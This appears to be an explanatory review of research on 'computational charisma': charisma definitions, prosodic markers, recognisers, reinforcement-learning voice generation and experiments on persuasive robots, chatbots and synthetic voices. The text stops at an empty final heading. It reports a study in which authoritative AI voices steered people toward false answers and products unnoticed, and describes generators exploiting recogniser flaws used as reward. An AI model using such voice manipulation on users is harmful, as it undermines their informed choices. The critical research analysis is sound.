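# Computational Charisma: the 2023 blueprint by Björn Schuller and colleagues for charismatic AI

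## What is the blueprint, and what do its authors mean by charisma?

Computational charisma is the project of building machines that can recognise charisma in people and appear charismatic themselves. Schuller, Amiriparian and colleagues (2023) set out the project in *Computational charisma*, a review article in *Frontiers in Computer Science*. "The blueprint" here means this article, whose subtitle includes the phrase "brick by brick blueprint".

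Björn Schuller and six of his eight co-authors are computer scientists at the University of Augsburg in Germany, and Schuller also belongs to a research group at Imperial College London. The other two, Lennart Seizer and Johanna Löchner, are psychologists at the University of Tübingen. The journal received the manuscript on 31 December 2022 and published it on 2 November 2023 after peer review. One of the three reviewers was Caroline Keating, whose theory of charisma the authors cite. The authors gathered findings from psychology, phonetics and machine learning and proposed how engineers might combine them. They ran no experiment and built no system, so each claim is about as strong as the studies behind it.

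The work belongs to affective computing, the field that builds machines to recognise, simulate or respond to human emotion. A typical product is a program that uses the sound of a caller's voice to estimate whether they are angry.

Schuller and colleagues want to extend such methods to charisma in two ways. Software could measure how charismatic a person is, for example to coach a speaker or find influential people in social media data. Engineers could also make a robot or voice assistant that users find charismatic. The authors consider both feasible with existing techniques.

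Schuller and colleagues treat speech as the primary channel of charisma. They grant that face, posture, touch and even smell can contribute, and that a person standing silently across a room may strike others as charismatic. They call this mere "being charismatic", much as one can look attractive or miserable. To affect an audience, they argue, a person needs a message, which speech carries. Speech also matters for a practical reason, since many artificial agents have only a voice. The argument is conceptual, and no measurement backs it. They later call it futile to rank the channels by importance, because such rankings rest on intuition or a handful of studies, which is hard to reconcile with naming speech the primary one. They also cite an experiment in which children saw only photographs of French election candidates, picked a "captain" from each pair, and mostly picked the winner.

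### From a gift to six questionnaire items

The authors define charisma as a person's ability to attract and potentially influence others, but warn that their "various approximations of a definition" may frustrate the reader.

The word "charisma" comes from the Greek for "gift of grace". The sociologist Max Weber brought it into social science in the early twentieth century. Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) recount in *Charisma* that he borrowed it from writing on religion to describe leaders who seem to hold superhuman powers and whom people follow out of enthusiasm, despair or hope. Because nobody can measure superhuman powers, the psychologist Robert House replaced them in the 1970s with things a researcher might observe. In his account, charismatic leaders set high expectations, express confidence that followers will meet them, and model the behaviour they ask for. Later researchers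 looked for charisma in ordinary offices, and some critics complained that they had tamed Weber's idea.

Tskhay, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Charisma in Everyday Life*, treated charisma as something that everyone has to some degree. According to Jarrett (2017), in *Psychologists have developed the first scientific test of everyday charisma*, they began by asking just over a hundred American volunteers to name four characteristics of charismatic people. *Assessment of the factorial and criterion validity of the General Charisma Inventory* (Rogoza, Blasco-Belled and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team sorted the resulting 408 descriptions into 100 categories. Further ratings of how well each category described charisma left 40 items, which factor analysis cut to ten and finally to six.

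Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few dimensions, or factors, behind many correlated answers. If people who say they know how to lead a group also tend to say they have a presence in a room, but neither answer is a good predictor of how often they smile, the method places the first two items on one factor and smiling on another. Tskhay and his co-authors found two factors. Influence is the ability to guide others, and its three items are "has a presence in a room", "has the ability to influence people" and "knows how to lead a group". Affability is the ability to put others at ease, and its items are "makes people feel comfortable", "smiles at people often" and "can get along with anyone". Respondents rate themselves on each item from 1 to 5.

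The two-factor structure has held up in at least one other language. Rogoza and colleagues gave a Spanish version to 756 adults and found that two factors fitted the answers well, while a single factor fitted them badly. The factors correlated weakly, at 0.22, so a person high on influence is only slightly more likely than others to be high on affability. This matters for machine design because the blueprint's idea of charisma requires both, and making an agent sound commanding will not also make it likeable.

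Tskhay's group also found that neither factor was related to intelligence, as measured by Raven's Matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning. Schuller and colleagues infer that charisma may depend more on interpersonal skill than on intelligence. Emotional intelligence and extraversion did correlate with both factors.

The authors also present a second model, from a popular book by Olivia Fox Cabane, who derives charisma from presence, power and warmth. Presence means attending fully to the person one is talking to. Power means apparent competence rather than high office, and warmth means empathy and openness. In the authors' examples, Martin Luther King had all three, while Steve Jobs was charismatic with only presence and power. They match power to influence and warmth to affability, and sum up both models by describing a charismatic person as someone able and willing to help you.

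Tskhay's model has stronger evidence behind it than Fox Cabane's. Tskhay and his co-authors extracted theirs from data and tested it on new samples, while Fox Cabane's comes from an advice book and the blueprint offers no comparable test of it. The overlap between the two therefore hardly counts as independent confirmation. "Presence" also means commanding a room's attention in the questionnaire but giving attention to someone else in the book, so an engineer would build quite different behaviour for each.

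According to Keating's theory, dominant behaviour makes people want to keep their distance, warm behaviour draws them in, and charisma arises when someone provokes both reactions at once. *Charismatic Nonverbal Displays by Leaders Signal Receptivity and Formidability* reports a test with 29 American politicians, in which separate groups of online participants rated each trait. Receptivity and formidability each predicted how charismatic a politician seemed. Authenticity did not, which is encouraging for attempts to create charisma artificially.

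### Why a machine could appear charismatic

The blueprint's case for charismatic machines rests on a short argument about how people judge one another:

1. Charisma is something that observers attribute to a person in a social situation.
2. Observers infer character from behaviour, and do so even when circumstances explain the behaviour better.
3. Programmers can make a machine imitate the relevant behaviour.
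4. So observers will attribute charisma to the machine, whether or not it has any such trait.

Psychologists call the tendency in step 2 the fundamental attribution error. In a classic experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, a coin toss decided which opinion a writer had to defend in an essay, and readers still thought the essay expressed what the writer believed. *Computational charisma* describes this as a bias that a designer can exploit. The authors add that the bias also applies to human speakers, so someone who learns to speak in a charismatic voice will seem charismatic even though their personality has not changed.

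For evidence that the error extends to machines, Schuller and colleagues rely on Horstmann and Krämer (2022), *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, in which 394 people took an online quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Some participants read that Pepper produced its feedback itself, others that programmers had written it beforehand. Those who were told about the programmers credited the robot with less agency, responsibility and competence. Yet harsh feedback made the robot seem less sociable, and knowing that it was following a script did not measurably reduce this effect. Horstmann and Krämer read this as a sign of the attribution error, but it is a fairly weak one. The sociability questions covered, among other things, whether the robot was rude or kind, and people can call a scripted insult rude without believing anything about the robot's character. Some participants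 also failed to recall which version they had been told.

*Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (2022) gives better support because it copies the essay experiment more closely. The experimenters showed 231 Americans a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana, delivered by a person or by the robot Pepper, and told them that the speaker had either chosen or been assigned the position. Viewers then guessed the speaker's true attitude on a scale from 1 (opposes) to 7 (supports). For the human speaker, the averages were 5.52 after the speech in favour and 3.89 after the speech against. For the robot, they were 5.78 and 2.56. Telling viewers that the position was assigned made no significant difference to the gap between the averages for the two speeches. People apparently read a real opinion into a robot's recited speech, and more readily than into a person's.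 However, an opinion on marijuana is narrower than charisma, so applying the result to charisma is an extrapolation.

The authors also use two ideas of charisma that don't fit together well. If charisma is only what observers attribute, as step 1 suggests, then a machine that everyone finds charismatic is charismatic, and nobody has made an error. Attributing charisma to a machine is an error only if charisma is a trait behind the behaviour and the machine lacks that trait. The authors speak of charisma as emerging through attribution, but they prefer models that centre on personality and behaviour, and they consistently write of machines that *appear* charismatic.

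### From seeming charismatic to having influence

So far the argument is about appearances, but most of the uses the authors imagine, such as therapy, sales or leading a team, require the listener to believe or do something different afterwards. This gap is easy to miss because the definition counts potential influence as part of charisma. The questionnaire has the same problem. Someone who agrees that they have "the ability to influence people" gets a higher charisma score, so any later correlation between charisma and influence is partly built in.

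Jarrett reports that Tskhay's group recorded students reading either a weak or a strong argument for wind energy, then had other people rate how persuasive the recordings were. With the weak argument, students who had scored themselves higher on influence were rated more persuasive. Affability helped women but made no difference for men. This is evidence of a link between charisma and persuasion, and the weak-argument result suggests that charisma can substitute for good reasons. But people may find a speaker persuasive without changing their minds, and the speakers were human rather than AI.

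Antonakis and colleagues argue that a concept should not be defined by its effects. If charismatic leaders are defined as those with extraordinary influence, no one can then discover that charisma produces influence. They also reject definitions based on what followers think of a leader, since that is an effect too, and definitions based on personality traits, because the same traits predict other kinds of leadership. They instead define charisma as a kind of behavior, "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling", where a signal is something a person visibly does, partly to communicate. On this definition a leader can be charismatic "without having any influence whatsoever". Influence follows only if the audience accepts the leader's values, so the same leader may inspire one crowd and repel another.

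The blueprint cites four earlier works by Antonakis but not this one, whose definition would change the project considerably. Researchers could look for charisma in what a speaker says and does, instead of asking observers for their impressions, and use experiments to test separately whether it moves anyone. A friendly hotel check-in robot, one of the blueprint's examples, would no longer count as charismatic, since it leads nobody and stands for no values. A machine that produced the right signals would arguably *be* charismatic, at least if people accepted it as a leader.

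Signalling theory also raises a difficulty that the attribution argument does not. A signal is informative when it is hard to fake, and according to the University of Lausanne's notice of the talk *Charisma is a costly signal*, Antonakis presents charisma as a skill that is difficult to emulate. If software can produce the signal easily, listeners lose a reason to take it as evidence of ability. We can't tell from either definition whether they would keep responding to it out of habit or learn to discount it.

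### The twelve charismatic leadership tactics

A list of techniques that people can learn combines both approaches. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011), Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti drew twelve "charismatic leadership tactics" from earlier research, nine of them verbal. Metaphors simplify a message and stir feeling, and stories make it easy to remember. Contrasts focus the message, rhetorical questions create anticipation, and lists, typically of three parts, make it seem complete. Expressing moral conviction and voicing what the group feels help listeners identify with the speaker. Setting high goals and showing confidence that people can reach them raise motivation. The three nonverbal tactics are an animated voice, facial expressions and gestures.

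A hypothetical voice assistant that helps people recover from knee surgery could say, "Please do your exercises today." Or it could say, "The third week feels like walking through wet sand, and everybody hates it. So why did you start? To climb your own stairs, to carry your own shopping, to sleep through the night. On Monday you managed four steps and today you managed nine. By June you will climb the whole flight, and I know you can."

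The second version opens with a metaphor and a shared sentiment. A rhetorical question then leads into a three-part list, a very short story contrasts Monday with today, and the ending sets a goal and expresses confidence in it. The version uses every verbal tactic except moral conviction. The assistant can add an animated voice but has no face or hands. It could use these words without feeling any confidence, which is the blueprint's point about imitation.

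According to *Computational charisma*, an analysis of nomination speeches between 1916 and 2008 showed that such techniques, including body language, had a significant impact on American presidential elections. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti report more narrowly that the nine verbal tactics predicted who won, beyond what a model based on the economy could. That is a correlation, and stronger candidates may also have had better speechwriters. Their experiments, in which training in the tactics raised people's charisma ratings, are stronger evidence that the tactics can make someone seem charismatic. The training took time, though, and a report in The Psychologist cautions that beginners who overdo the tactics can slide into self-parody.

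## How would a machine recognise and produce charisma?

To recognise or produce charisma, a program needs quantities it can measure or set, rather than advice a person could follow, such as "use an animated voice". Phoneticians look for these quantities by playing recordings to listeners, collecting charisma ratings, and checking which properties of the sound rise and fall with the ratings. Most candidates belong to prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, tempo, rhythm and pausing of speech.

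Schuller and colleagues take their summary of the prosodic markers of charisma from *What Makes a Speaker Charismatic?* (Yang, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), in which 97 online workers rated twenty-second clips of 30 men and 30 women. Voices that were louder, higher and faster, and whose pitch varied more, got higher ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.32 for loudness to 0.57 for pitch variation in men, so no single property comes close to determining how charismatic someone sounds.

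Word choice also affects how listeners judge a speaker. According to *Computational charisma*, informal language makes a speaker seem warmer, "we" and "you" improve first impressions, and disfluencies such as "uh" and restarted sentences work against the speaker. Listeners also gave lower ratings to political speakers who used many content words for each function word, which suggests that packing in information can backfire. The evidence on first-person pronouns is mixed. The paper cites research on politicians in which these pronouns went with higher ratings in speech, though not in transcripts, while Yang and colleagues found that they went with lower ratings. The politicians were probably saying "we" while the speakers in Yang's clips were talking about themselves, a difference that a program would miss if it counted all first-person pronouns together.

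### Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg

The best-known example in this research compares two chief executives. In *What Makes Business Speakers Sound Charismatic?*, Niebuhr, Brem and colleagues (2020) analysed about 22 minutes of Steve Jobs presenting the iPhone 4 and iPad 2, and 21 minutes of Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook's annual conference. For evidence that Jobs had the more charismatic voice, they relied on an earlier test in which 93 listeners heard clips filtered to make the words unintelligible. The listeners rated Jobs higher as a manager and leader, but were not significantly more willing to invest in his company.

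These are the figures for the passages aimed at customers:

| | Jobs | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | 214 Hz | 169 Hz |
| Pitch range within a phrase | 24.9 semitones | 12.3 semitones |
| Length of a phrase | 1.25 s | 1.49 s |
| Length of an intended pause | 0.56 s | 0.83 s |
| Syllables per second | 5.04 | 6.16 |
| Disfluencies in 10–11 minutes | 14 | 34 |
| Emphasised words in 10–11 minutes | 70 | 16 |

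Jobs's pitch ranged over about two octaves within a phrase, and Zuckerberg's over one. Nearly everything in the table fits what the researchers expected from earlier studies of politicians. The exception is speed, because faster speech was expected to sound more charismatic, but Zuckerberg spoke faster than Jobs.

Niebuhr and colleagues explain this with an "effectiveness window", in which speaking faster helps up to a point and then does harm. At six syllables per second, Zuckerberg was swallowing his consonants. This is plausible, but unless someone sets the window's limits in advance, the explanation can fit almost any result. When one of the paper's reviewers asked for the numbers, the researchers replied that they had modelled the windows for quite a few parameters but could not publish them because a spin-off company of the University of Southern Denmark holds the rights.

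A comparison of two men also can't show which of their many differences listeners respond to. It gives an engineer a list of features to adjust, but not how much to adjust each one.

### Why there is no fixed recipe

Schuller and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, writing with some irony that "we 'only' have to define the acceptable range" of each marker. That range depends on the speaker, the listener and the occasion.

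When Yang and colleagues analysed male and female speakers separately, loudness predicted charisma only for women, and pitch level and speed only for men. Varied pitch was the only acoustic marker that predicted charisma for both. The listener's gender also matters. Katz-Navon, Aharonson and Malachi (2025), in *The Charismatic Lecturer's Voice*, had 900 students rate recordings of 200 lecturers. Students who judged a lecturer of their own gender responded mainly to pitch, and those who judged the other gender mostly to loudness or rhythm. Audio compression may also affect the result. *Women, Be Aware that Your Vocal Charisma can Dwindle in Remote Meetings* reports that it makes speakers sound less charismatic, and that the effect is stronger for women.

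Role and occasion can change the markers of charisma or even reverse them. In one study the blueprint cites, politicians averaged a charisma rating of 3.28 for campaign speeches and 2.90 for interviews. Yang and colleagues mention research on male lecturers in which slower speech and a narrower pitch range sounded *more* charismatic. Enthusiasm and competence both contribute to charisma, but a high, lively voice conveys the first and a low voice the second, so a designer has to decide which matters more before choosing a pitch. *Then, What is Charisma?* compared the phrases that drew cheers in two politicians' speeches with those that did not, and concluded that charisma is hard to attribute to any fixed set of prosodic features.

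Culture is the least explored of these limits. *Computational charisma* acknowledges that its markers come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. It gives the example of talking over someone, which can signal conflict in an "Anglo" style of conversation and interest in a "Latin" one. Schuller and colleagues add that they know of no study of how the markers differ across cultures. This is slightly overstated, because they cite an experiment that altered the pitch and pauses of Italian and French political speech and compared ratings across cultures, although both cultures are Western.

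A newer study, *Speaker or Language?* (Hosseini-Kivanani, Taghva and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the language from that of the speaker. It measured 41 acoustic features in spontaneous speech from ten Luxembourg politicians, using 20 sentences in Luxembourgish and 20 in French from each. For a typical feature, differences between speakers accounted for 56% of the variance and language for 0.5%. Still, 18 features shifted reliably when the politicians changed language. For instance, their phrases ended on a higher pitch in French, and their voices carried more energy at middle frequencies in Luxembourgish. Neither language scored higher on an index that combined six charisma markers.

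For an engineer, this suggests that which speaker a machine imitates matters far more than which of these two languages it uses. The finding is little evidence about culture in general, because all ten politicians live in one small, rich European country. The study shows how bilinguals speak, but it didn't test what audiences find charismatic, because no listeners rated the recordings.

### Recognising charisma

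A charisma recogniser is fairly ordinary machine learning. Developers collect recordings, ask several people to rate each one, and average the ratings. Software then converts each recording into a row of numbers. These can be acoustic features familiar to phoneticians, such as average pitch or the number of pauses. They can also be an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the clip, produced by a neural network already trained on large amounts of audio. A model learns to predict the average rating from these numbers, and the developers test it on recordings that were not used in training. Embeddings may capture more than hand-picked features, but they are useless for coaching because a speaker wouldn't know how to change a particular number in one.

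The blueprint mostly describes detectors for parts of charisma. For power, it cites programs that detect filled pauses in student presentations. For warmth, it describes a language model that rates empathy in replies on mental health forums. Presence might show in asking questions, making eye contact, or pausing briefly before answering. Nobody had tested whether combining the outputs of such detectors gives a good estimate of charisma, and Schuller and colleagues do not say how to weight them.

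The paper's most developed example concerns entrainment, the tendency of two speakers to adapt to each other during a conversation. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from that code. An autoencoder trained on one person's voice rebuilds that voice more accurately than others, so the size of its errors, called the reconstruction error, can measure how much another voice differs from that person's.

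Amiriparian and other researchers applied this to 394 people from six cultures (Chinese, Hungarian, German, British, Serbian and Greek) who discussed an advertisement in pairs. They trained the autoencoder on one partner and ran it on the other. In all six cultures the error tended to fall as the conversation went on, which suggests the partners' voices were becoming more alike. Adaptation in word use was clearer in some cultures than others, and strongest among the British.

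The link between entrainment and charisma is indirect. Other researchers have linked vocal adaptation to experts' ratings of a therapist's empathy, and empathy is part of warmth, which is part of charisma. But the error could also fall because two strangers were both relaxing in front of a microphone.

After the blueprint, Kathan, Amiriparian and colleagues from the same group tested charisma recognition directly in *Automatic Speech-Based Charisma Recognition and the Impact of Integrating Auxiliary Characteristics* (2024). They trained models on speech labelled for charisma, using interpretable acoustic features as well as embeddings from two audio Transformers, a type of large neural network. They then added labels for five impressions closely related to charisma: enthusiastic, likeable, attractive, warm and leader-like. Finally, they adapted the best model to individual speakers. Both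 steps improved the predictions, and the best correlation between predicted and labelled charisma was 0.43.

The prediction accounts for about 19% of the variance in the scores (the square of the correlation). If the scores follow a bell curve, a recogniser this accurate would pick the more charismatic of two random speakers about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the remaining 81% of the variance may be impossible to predict because listeners disagree. Yang and colleagues measured agreement on charisma at 0.296, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

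The blueprint's abstract called automatic measurement "quite feasible". A correlation of 0.43 supports this claim if "feasible" means that a voice carries some usable information about charisma. A program this accurate could find broad patterns in thousands of recordings, but it would poorly measure one person's progress in a course, which is one of the uses Computational Charisma proposes.

Newer results are better, though they come from different recordings. In *Charisma in a Few Seconds* (Linke, Niebuhr and colleagues, 2026), PICSA, a program that combines 21 acoustic features into one charisma score, had a correlation of 0.62 with the average ratings of thirty listeners. Its scores explained about 38% of the variance in those ratings, from clips of only one or two seconds. But the 92 clips came from just four people, so the program may have succeeded partly by telling their voices apart.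 Niebuhr runs the speech company that paid the listeners. Linke and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.897 for synthetic voices, or about 80% of the variance. An earlier paper, *Affective learning and the charismatic lecturer*, reports accuracy above 0.9 for sorting lecturers into rating classes, but accuracy is not comparable with a correlation.

What counts as charismatic depends on the occasion, and better models alone won't solve that problem. *Assessment of Personality Dimensions Across Situations Using Conversational Speech* (2025) notes that affective computing models often have no way to adjust to context. A recogniser trained on campaign speeches might give a good interview a low score just because it differs from a speech.

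### Producing charisma from known markers

Schuller and colleagues describe two ways to give a machine a charismatic voice. In the expert-based approach, a developer starts from the published markers and raises the pitch of synthetic speech, widens its pitch range or shortens its phrases. The developer can make these changes while the software produces the audio or by altering a finished recording.

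*On incorporating social speaker characteristics in synthetic speech* (2022) describes an attempt to generate a female voice that would score high on both warmth and competence. The researchers had already used linear regression on commercial Google and Amazon voices to find acoustic features that affect how warm and competent a voice seems.

This approach is attractive because people can inspect it. If the voice sounds strained, the developer knows which setting to change. But it has all the gaps of the research on markers, including the unpublished windows. Most of the markers are also only correlated with charisma, so turning one up in a synthetic voice may not have the effect it has in a person who changes many things at once.

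### Producing charisma by trial and error

The learning-based route uses reinforcement learning instead of a recipe. The system tries things out and gradually favours whatever earns a higher numerical reward. Schuller and colleagues mention three possible sources of reward: users' ratings of how charismatic the output is, the score of an automatic recogniser, and success at a task that benefits from charisma.

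Take the assistant for knee-surgery patients again, and let it vary only its pitch. All the numbers here are invented. The assistant can lower its voice by two semitones, leave it alone, or raise it by two or four. Each time, it picks a shift, speaks to a patient and receives a reward. It then updates the average for that shift:

new average = old average + (reward − old average) / number of trials

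If the +2 voice has averaged 3.8 over ten ratings and the eleventh patient gives it a 5, the new average is 3.8 + 1.2/11, or about 3.91. The assistant uses the best shift so far most of the time and occasionally tries the others, in case early results were a fluke. After many patients the averages might look like this:

| Pitch shift (semitones) | Listeners' rating (1–5) | Recogniser's score (1–5) | Patients who did their exercises |
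|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.1 | 2.6 | **58%** |
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 55% |
| +2 | **3.9** | 3.5 | 51% |
| +4 | 3.3 | **4.1** | 44% |

The assistant settles on +2 when the reward is listeners' ratings and on +4 when it is the recogniser's score. The recogniser in this example learned from recordings in which higher voices did better, but few of those voices were as high as +4, so its score keeps rising even after people begin to hear strain. The assistant settles on −2 when the reward is exercises, perhaps because patients trust medical advice given in a calm, low voice.

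The −2 voice is also the one that listeners found least charismatic. The blueprint accepts task success as a reward because the winning voice "seems to be" the most charismatic, since it does best at a task that charisma helps with. That inference fails if something else, such as pressure, produced the success, and the system would still keep whatever worked. Of the three rewards, only ratings measure charisma as the blueprint defines it, but they are slow and expensive to collect. A recogniser can score thousands of clips overnight, but this also gives the system thousands of chances to find clips that the recogniser wrongly scores as charismatic. A sensible developer would use the recogniser to find promising clips and then have people rate the highest-scoring ones.

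Schuller and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to discover charismatic behaviour that nobody knows about yet. This could happen, but a high score from a recogniser would not prove it, because the recogniser might be wrong about an odd new way of speaking. Only listeners could tell whether it was charismatic.

### How much of this is a plan?

*Computational charisma* is specific about the markers and existing detectors, but much less specific about the learning loop. The loop's nearest precedent is a system that other researchers trained to produce emotional speech, using an emotion recogniser to judge whether the intended emotion came across. Schuller and colleagues propose no dataset of speech rated for charisma and no architecture for the generator. They also give no evaluation protocol, so it is unclear who should judge the finished voice, what it should be compared with, and what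 result would count as failure. They suggest hierarchical reinforcement learning, which would organise behaviour in levels from empathy and humour down to storytelling and then to details of speech, but they do not work out the method.

LAION, a non-profit that releases open AI models and data, has since built something close to the recogniser-driven loop, for acting rather than charisma. LAION's *Evolving director instructions for character voices* describes a text-to-speech model that takes directions in plain English. LAION generated 4,845 clips for ten characters and used automatic recognisers to find the directions that scored best. This was a search over instructions rather than reinforcement learning, because the model itself did not change. In a later round, described in LAION's *MOSS-TTS-Local Voice Acting*, the reward combines scores for qualities such as pitch, dominance, emotion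 and genuineness, and shrinks if the words are garbled, since an unintelligible clip might otherwise score highest.

Speech generation has improved a great deal since 2023, when *Computational Charisma* already described the best synthetic speech as almost indistinguishable from human speech. Askable, a research company, had people compare 17 text-to-speech models with the human recordings they were imitating. Eight of the models scored higher than the humans, partly because the human recordings contained background noise and hesitations. For *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri played four human and four synthetic voices to 75 people. According to the Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?*, the listeners often mistook the synthetic voices for human ones but found them less attractive on average. Attractiveness is related to charisma but not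 the same thing, so the result suggests only that a voice can pass for human and still lack appeal.

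## Does artificial charisma change what people do?

*Computational charisma* relies on studies of human leaders rather than machines for evidence that charisma changes what people do. The most relevant studies are of leaders who appear on screens, since a voice assistant or avatar isn't physically present with its users either.

### Human leaders on screens

In *Virtual charismatic leadership and signaling theory* (2021), Ernst, Banks and colleagues tested whether people perform better for leaders who use the twelve charismatic leadership tactics. They ran one face-to-face experiment in the United States, with 121 people, and five virtual experiments in the United States, Austria, France, India and Mexico, with 124 to 137 people each. They then combined their results with those of earlier experiments.

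They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly the typical spread between individuals). If workers who hear a plain speech pack 50 boxes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a d of 0.52 would mean that workers who hear a charismatic speech average about 55. The average worker in the charismatic-speech group would then pack more boxes than about 70% of the plain-speech group. A d of 0.01 would mean an average of 50.1 boxes.

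Across the four in-person experiments d was 0.52, and across the six virtual ones it was 0.01. The figure for all ten was 0.21, which is almost exactly what a simple average gives:

(4 × 0.52 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.214

So the overall effect comes from the in-person experiments, and 0.21 is a poor guide to either setting.

Small samples probably don't explain the virtual result. Effects in the individual virtual experiments ranged from −0.25 to 0.17, about the spread that chance would produce around zero with some 130 people in each. But the five new experiments had 651 participants in total, enough to make an effect even half the size of the in-person one unlikely. The reason the tactics failed is less clear. In a further virtual study with 129 people, they improved some of the listeners' evaluations, so people may notice charisma on a screen without working any harder in response.

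The preprint of *Computational charisma* gives the in-person, overall and virtual figures, including the 0.01. The published version says only that the meta-analysis yielded "large to moderate effect sizes", so its readers don't learn that the virtual experiments found almost no effect on performance. Ernst and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for the in-person and overall figures, but then contrast them with the virtual one. (By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.2 a small one.) Both versions of the blueprint recommend studying the markers of charisma because so much communication is now virtual.

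A field experiment by Nieken (2022) is somewhat more encouraging. Gig workers received a neutral or a charismatic message as text, audio or video. The neutral message led to less output as video than as text or audio. The charismatic video led to more output than the neutral one, and output did not differ significantly across the three formats of the charismatic message. The charismatic tactics seem to have removed a disadvantage of video rather than given leaders a general advantage.

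Nieken also checked whether scores on a standard leadership questionnaire predicted how much people worked. They did not, although the charismatic messages got higher charisma scores. Training a machine on users' ratings, as the blueprint proposes, might therefore not make it better at motivating people.

### Robots with the prosody of Steve Jobs

In *Speech Melody Matters*, published before the blueprint, Fischer, Niebuhr and colleagues tested charismatic prosody in robots. They took an ordinary synthetic male voice and made two versions of each utterance, one modelled on Steve Jobs's keynote speeches and one on Mark Zuckerberg's. They adjusted eight properties, including pitch level, pitch range, loudness, tempo, pauses and hesitations. They did not change the voice quality, so neither version sounded like the man himself. Still, thirteen listeners who had just watched the real speeches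 recognised the Jobs style 82% of the time and the Zuckerberg style 69%.

Zuckerberg's fast, slurred and hesitant delivery was hard to synthesise, so the researchers lengthened some syllables instead. This made his version the slower of the two.

Researchers ran three studies with different robots. In the first, a small humanoid in an online video asked viewers to fill in the longer of two questionnaires, though both were the same length. In the second, two toy-like robots recommended rival sights for an imaginary trip to Paris, and participants chose between their recommendations seven times. In the third, a large service robot lectured students about healthy living, and the researchers later offered the students a bowl of fruit and sweets.

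| Study | Participants | Behaviour | Jobs style | Zuckerberg style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online video | 209 | Chose the longer questionnaire | 79% | 72% |
| Trip to Paris | 15 | Followed the robot's suggestion | 59% | 41% |
| Health lecture | 31 | Took fruit rather than sweets | 44% | 33% |

The service robot also offered to check the students' blood pressure, and the researchers noted whether those who went on to another experiment took the stairs or the lift. Everyone accepted the check and everyone took the stairs, so neither measure could show a difference between the voices.

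All three differences in the table favour Jobs, but the statistics are weak. The researchers report only the Paris difference as significant on its own (p = 0.043), but their test result (t = 2.11 with 14 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also report that the questionnaire and fruit results become significant when pooled, on a one-tailed test with a chi-squared of 3.5. Adding up the counts behind their percentages gives a chi-squared of only about 1.4, far from significant.

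The ratings are more consistent. In all three studies, people found the Jobs-style robot more enthusiastic, charming and passionate. They did not find it significantly more persuasive or convincing in any of the studies. The researchers did not include the synthesiser's unaltered voice, so it is unclear whether the Jobs style helped or the other version's drawn-out syllables and hesitations put people off.

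According to Fischer and colleagues, two earlier experiments found that more expressive synthetic speech did not make robots more persuasive. They suggest that this was because the experimenters changed only pitch, whereas charismatic speakers differ in many features. That is plausible, but listeners in one of the experiments barely noticed the change, which could also explain the null result. Wording may matter more than prosody. Other researchers, using the tour-planning task that Fischer's team borrowed for their Paris study, found that people more often followed robots whose language signalled expertise, for instance through metaphors and a logical order.

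A later experiment from the same Danish university had more success. In *Charismatic speech features in robot instructions enhance team creativity* (Fucinato, Niebuhr and colleagues, 2023), a robot led student teams through a creative task in either a charismatic or a plainer voice. Brewer Gillham, a writer at the journal's publisher, describes the set-up in a summary, *Can charismatic robots help teams be more creative?* (2023). Students from five university classes brainstormed ideas from images and then used them to invent a chocolate product. The robot appeared only in videos, where it introduced the task, told the teams there were no bad ideas and congratulated them at the end.

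The teams that heard the charismatic voice produced more original and more elaborate ideas, and rated the robot and their own teamwork more highly. The other teams saw themselves as more resilient and efficient, possibly because they had to organise themselves without a charismatic leader. This is the best evidence so far that a charismatic machine voice can change what people produce, even when the robot appears on a screen. Brainstorming may depend more on encouragement than the tasks in the virtual leadership experiments did. The researchers caution that the classes' earlier experiences may have affected the results. Fischer and Niebuhr also worked on both robot papers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

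Schuller and colleagues call their blueprint "first-of-its-kind", which may be fair for a broad review. But they do not cite *Speech Melody Matters*, in which Fischer and colleagues had already done what Schuller's team calls expert-based generation and measured its effect on behaviour as well as on ratings.

### Chatbots with a personality

A text chatbot can express charisma only through its words. For *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues built eight chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Each was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The study had 360 participants, who each talked to one chatbot. An optimistic and authoritative chatbot comes fairly close to the blueprint's mix of warmth and power, though none of these traits is charisma itself.

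The chatbot's overall personality had no significant effect on donations, but people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot were in a worse mood, felt less affinity with the cause, and found the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent. They still tended to donate more, although the researchers had predicted that optimism would work better.

This casts doubt on the assumption that a more appealing machine is more influential. Participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to give more, so being appealing may still help. But a gloomy plea can apparently raise money in some other way, perhaps by making people feel bad enough to want to do something about it.

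*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects with voices. The researchers made synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin sound authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant, and tested whether this could steer people towards a product or a false answer. An authoritative voice raised the share of people who picked the false answer from 22.7% to 77.3%, and the share who picked the target product from 2.9% to 61.7%. Moderate friendliness or emotion often worked best, and exaggeration could backfire. For example, a voice that sounded too urgent could provoke resistance. Participants often did not notice the manipulation.

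These numbers are hard to reconcile with the small differences in the robot studies. The main experiment had only 36 participants, and it is easier to influence a choice between options someone has no strong views about than to change a habit or a conviction. Authority is also closer to power than to charisma as a whole. Even so, the study is a reason not to conclude from Fischer's weak results that the sound of a machine's voice can't affect decisions.

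### Why AI is persuasive in text

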